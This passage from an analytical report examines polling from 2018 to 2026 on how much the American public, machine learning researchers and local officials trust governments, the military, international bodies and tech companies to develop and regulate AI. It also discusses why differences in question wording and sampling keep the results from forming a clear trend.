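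Even if the finding of no link for AI is correct, it is not directly comparable with the food studies. Those studies typically asked about the institutions that make or regulate a product and whether people would accept it. The 2018 survey asked about AI in general, which one respondent might take to mean film recommendations and another robots. Trust may matter more when people know whose AI they are judging, as the facial recognition figures suggest. A closer test would ask whether people support a particular system and randomly vary which organisation is named as its builder.

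### Party and who holds office

Later surveys by Pew do break trust down by party, at least for government. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2025), a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Pew's Eileen Yam discussed a survey in which 70 percent of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, compared with 54 percent of Democrats. The figures probably come from Pew Research Center (2025), which reports a survey of 5,410 adults conducted in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Robert Wiblin's post about the interview is consistent with this, since it mentions Pew surveys of over 5,000 adults and 1,000 AI experts.

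In Pew's international survey in spring 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Democrats had previously been the more trusting party, by 16 points.

This reversal is consistent with people answering partly according to who runs the government. Most of the change was among Republicans. At most 30 percent of them had more than a little confidence in 2024, so the share expressing trust rose by at least 24 points. Among Democrats, it fell by at most 10 points.

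However, the earlier survey asked about confidence in the government, while the 2025 survey asked about trust in the country, which may appeal to national pride. That could have raised the 2025 figures, especially among Republicans. But a change of wording that affected both parties equally could not have reversed the gap between them. Federal AI policy also changed when Trump returned to office, so some people may have been reacting to the policy rather than to the president. Two surveys are not enough to separate these explanations.

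The parties seem to have differed much less in their attitudes to AI itself. According to a digest of the 80,000 Hours interview, Pew found no significant party differences in use of AI, or in excitement or concern about it. The digest concludes that the public is "not polarized on AI along partisan lines", at least so far. That may be true of the technology, but the 2025 figures make it hard to say the same of trust in the government to regulate it.

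Trump was also president in June 2018. If people trust the federal government more when their own party holds the presidency, Republicans should have rated it higher than Democrats did on managing AI, and a gap as large as Pew's would probably show up in Zhang and Dafoe's data. State governments are a useful comparison because a new president does not change who runs them. A Republican lead on the federal government but not on state governments would suggest that the presidency affected trust, while a similar lead on both would suggest a more general difference in how the parties saw government and AI.

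## What later surveys found

Fifteen months after the 2018 survey, Zhang, Dafoe and four other researchers asked people who work on AI a similar question. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that these experts trusted international and scientific bodies much more than the American public did, and the US military much less.

### Machine learning researchers

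Zhang and colleagues emailed 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey, and 434 rated their trust in actors. Just over half worked in North America and a third in Europe. They saw randomly chosen actors, as the public had, and rated each from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust). Most actors received only about 100 to 130 ratings, so the margins of error are 0.1 to 0.2 points.

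The table compares the mean trust scores. A dash means there is no comparable rating.

| Actor | All researchers | Researchers in the US | Public, "develop" | Public, "manage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military | – | 0.73 | 1.56 | – |
| Intelligence agencies (NSA, FBI, CIA) | – | – | 1.21 to 1.28 | – |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.11 | – | 1.05 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.77 | – | 1.06 |
| Research organisation such as CERN | 2.08 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.27 |
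| Scientific organisation such as AAAI | 2.12 | 2.09 | – | 1.35 |
| Partnership on AI | 1.89 | 1.86 | – | 1.35 |
| Tech companies | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| Amazon | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

In their own comparison, Zhang and colleagues merge the public's two ratings of companies and of CERN into one score, and do the same for the three intelligence agencies. For unclear reasons, the merged scores are 0.04 to 0.10 points lower than averages of the separate ratings, so the table lists the ratings separately.

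The researchers answered a different question. They had to suppose that each organisation was in a position "to strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI", and then say how much they trusted it to do so in the public's best interests. This question combines developing AI with managing it. They may also have taken "advanced AI" to mean something more powerful than the spam filters and film recommendations that the public had just read about.

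The 2018 survey gives a rough idea of how much such wording matters. Switching from "develop" to "manage" moved the scores of the seven actors on both lists by only 0.06 to 0.16 points. The gaps between researchers and the public are larger, at 0.83 points for the military, 0.77 for scientific organisations, 0.68 for the UN and 0.54 for the Partnership on AI. A question that made people generally more or less trusting also could not explain why researchers trusted the military less than the public did but the UN more. The public rated the military half a point above the UN, while US researchers rated it a full point below.

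Nationality doesn't explain these gaps either, because researchers in the US gave much the same scores as researchers elsewhere. Professional loyalty may explain part of the gap for AAAI, which is a society for AI researchers, but not the gap for the UN.

The wording could still have lowered trust in the military more than in other actors, since letting an army "strongly shape" advanced AI may sound more alarming than letting it develop some. But the researchers' other answers suggest that their distrust was real. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Google had recently decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Defense Department project using computer vision, and 59 percent supported that decision, while 9 percent opposed it. But only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

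The US military's score is based on just 56 ratings, and only 17 percent of the people Zhang and colleagues contacted took part. Academics were more likely to respond, and they gave the military 0.54, compared with 1.00 from researchers in industry. But even the industry score is far below the public's 1.56. If researchers in the US responded at the overall rate, those who did not respond would have to average about 1.7 for the whole group to match the public, which seems unlikely.

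Researchers and the public differed less in their trust of companies than the scores for "tech companies" suggest. The public rated that general phrase, whereas the researchers' 0.98 is an average over ten named firms, including the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. Leaving those three out raises the average to about 1.18. The researchers' scores for Google and Microsoft were similar to the public's, and both groups trusted Facebook least of the American companies. The main exception is Amazon, which researchers scored about 0.4 points lower than the public did.

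The surveyed researchers did not rate their trust in intelligence agencies or universities. On average, they mildly opposed colleagues building surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, but this opposition concerns one use of AI and does not measure trust in the agencies.

### Local officials

Zhang also worked on a survey of elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships, reported in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered 524 officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, with increases in both parties.

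The main findings from the survey of officials cover whether to regulate AI and which policies would help, but include no ratings of who should govern it. Eighty percent of officials favoured stricter data privacy rules, and 72 percent favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. An official who wants such rules may still doubt that Congress or a federal agency would write good ones, so these answers cannot be compared with the public's 27 percent trust in the federal government to manage AI.

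Hatz and colleagues found that 52 percent of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent felt adequately informed. The public has similar doubts about regulators. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research in this field, cites a 2023 poll in which 63 percent of US adults thought regulators understood emerging technologies too poorly to regulate them effectively. Low trust in government may therefore reflect doubts about competence as much as about motives, which the 2018 question asked about together.

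### Public trust in 2026

Polling from 2026 shows low trust in both government and business. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that 59 percent had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly", the same as in 2024.

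The national change was small, but the partisan pattern reversed after Trump returned to office. Distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, this time in surveys that used the same wording.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a survey with Bentley University in which 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Trust had risen gradually for two years to 31 percent in 2025, and the new figure is still above those for 2023 and 2024. Views changed most among 18- to 29-year-olds, whose trust fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

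*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults conducted from 19 to 23 March, found that 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69 percent in April 2025. Seventy-six percent said businesses were not transparent enough about their use of it. A second Quinnipiac poll, released under the same title on 30 September, found that 24 percent had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74 percent had not so much or none, including 45 percent who had none.

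People can want more regulation and still distrust the regulator. In the September poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Pew's results suggest that many of the same people would doubt that the federal government could enforce such standards well. The word "independent" may have raised support because it did not commit respondents to any particular institution.

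*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 percent of adults trusted neither political party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats more and 21 percent the Republicans. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Respondents were comparing the two parties, so those who picked one may still have had little confidence in it.

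### Universities and the military

None of these 2026 results covers universities or the military, the two actors the public trusted most to develop AI in 2018. The closest later comparison is a global survey from October 2022, which Dreksler and colleagues summarise. It measured confidence in institutions to regulate and govern AI in the public's best interests. Forty-seven percent of respondents had high or complete confidence in their national universities, 47 percent in security and defence forces, and 34 percent in technology companies.

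The order resembles the American one from 2018, although this question was about governing AI rather than developing it. But the percentages combine many countries, between which confidence varied widely, so they cannot show how Americans would rank the same institutions. The most promising source of newer ratings is the team's next study, which covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* gives as its headline finding that more than half of people were unwilling to trust AI itself.

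The American evidence is better on attitudes to the military's use of AI. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 51 percent of Americans opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. They were evenly split on using AI in surveillance for security purposes. In an earlier study cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 72 percent of US respondents found it ethically permissible for the military to use missiles that autonomously search for and destroy targets if a human had to authorise the strike, but only 17 percent did if no human authorisation was required.

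These results support Zhang's suggestion that the military's high rating in 2018 depended on people not having particular weapons in mind. They don't prove it, because someone can object to one weapon and still trust the military more than Google. None of the studies included the experiment Zhang proposed to test the idea.

### Why the results do not form a trend

In 2018, about 60 percent of respondents had little or no confidence in the federal government to manage AI. Pew's figures were 62 percent in 2024 and 67 percent in 2026, but these don't necessarily show a decline in trust, because the questions were different. The 2018 question was about whether the government would act in the public's best interests, while Pew's was about whether it could regulate AI "effectively". A person who thinks officials mean well but lack the expertise could answer the two questions differently.

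The figures for companies show how much the choice of question matters.

| Survey | Who was rated, and for what | Trust (%) | Little or no trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Tech companies, to develop AI in the public's best interests | 44 | 43 |
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Tech companies, to manage AI in the public's best interests | 42 | 45 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | at most 41 | 59 |
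| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27 | at most 73 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | 24 | 74 |

Trust appears to have fallen by about 20 points since 2018 based on Quinnipiac's result, but the fall from the 2018 rating for managing AI could be as small as one point based on Pew's figures. In 2026 alone, trust ranges from 24 percent to perhaps 41 percent, depending on whether people judged companies, businesses in general or company leaders.

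Polls from 2023 differ even more. In July, 82 percent of US voters agreed that tech executives can't be trusted to regulate the industry themselves. In October, 48 percent of US adults said they trusted tech companies to ensure that the AI they develop is safe, according to a survey in the review by Dreksler and colleagues. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months. People may well trust a company to test its products but not to write its own rules, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them.

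The answer scales differ too. Gallup and Quinnipiac counted "some" trust, which is probably easier to profess than the "fair amount" of confidence that Zhang and Dafoe required, so the scales alone should make the 2026 figures higher. "Don't know" answers don't explain the lower figures either. Only about 2 percent of people gave Quinnipiac no opinion on AI leaders, compared with 12 percent on tech companies as developers in 2018. Without those people, trust is 51 percent in 2018 and 24 percent in the Quinnipiac poll. Trust in companies may therefore have fallen, but the size of any fall is unknown.

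Differences in how pollsters recruited respondents could also explain some of the apparent fall. YouGov drew its sample from people who had chosen to join its panel, whereas AP-NORC and Quinnipiac select people at random. Dreksler and colleagues cite Pew research in which 4 to 7 percent of respondents in opt-in online polls gave bogus answers that tended to be positive. If that happened in 2018, the trust ratings were a few points too high.

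Repeating the same question to comparable samples would avoid most of these problems, but few researchers have done so for long. Dreksler and colleagues found that most countries, including the United States, lack high-quality surveys that track opinion about AI over time. They used a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, with more than half of the surveys and polls coming from the last two years. Only 11 percent of the questions offered a "don't know" option, so most are hard to compare with the 2018 survey even when the wording is similar. Pew and Gallup have since built short series, starting in 2024 for Pew and 2023 for Gallup. Gallup's figures rose before they fell, so comparing only 2018 with 2026 could miss changes of direction in between.

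Repeating the 2018 questions exactly would still not measure trust in quite the same actors. OpenAI was a little-known non-profit in 2018, but in February 2026, 44 percent of American adults said they used its chatbot, ChatGPT, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The federal government has changed hands twice since 2018, and Facebook's parent company is now called Meta.

AI has also changed since 2018. Respondents that year read about spam filters and translation, while in March 2026 Quinnipiac introduced AI as technology that can create text and images and make decisions. About half of American adults now use chatbots, so many people rating AI companies today are judging products they have used.
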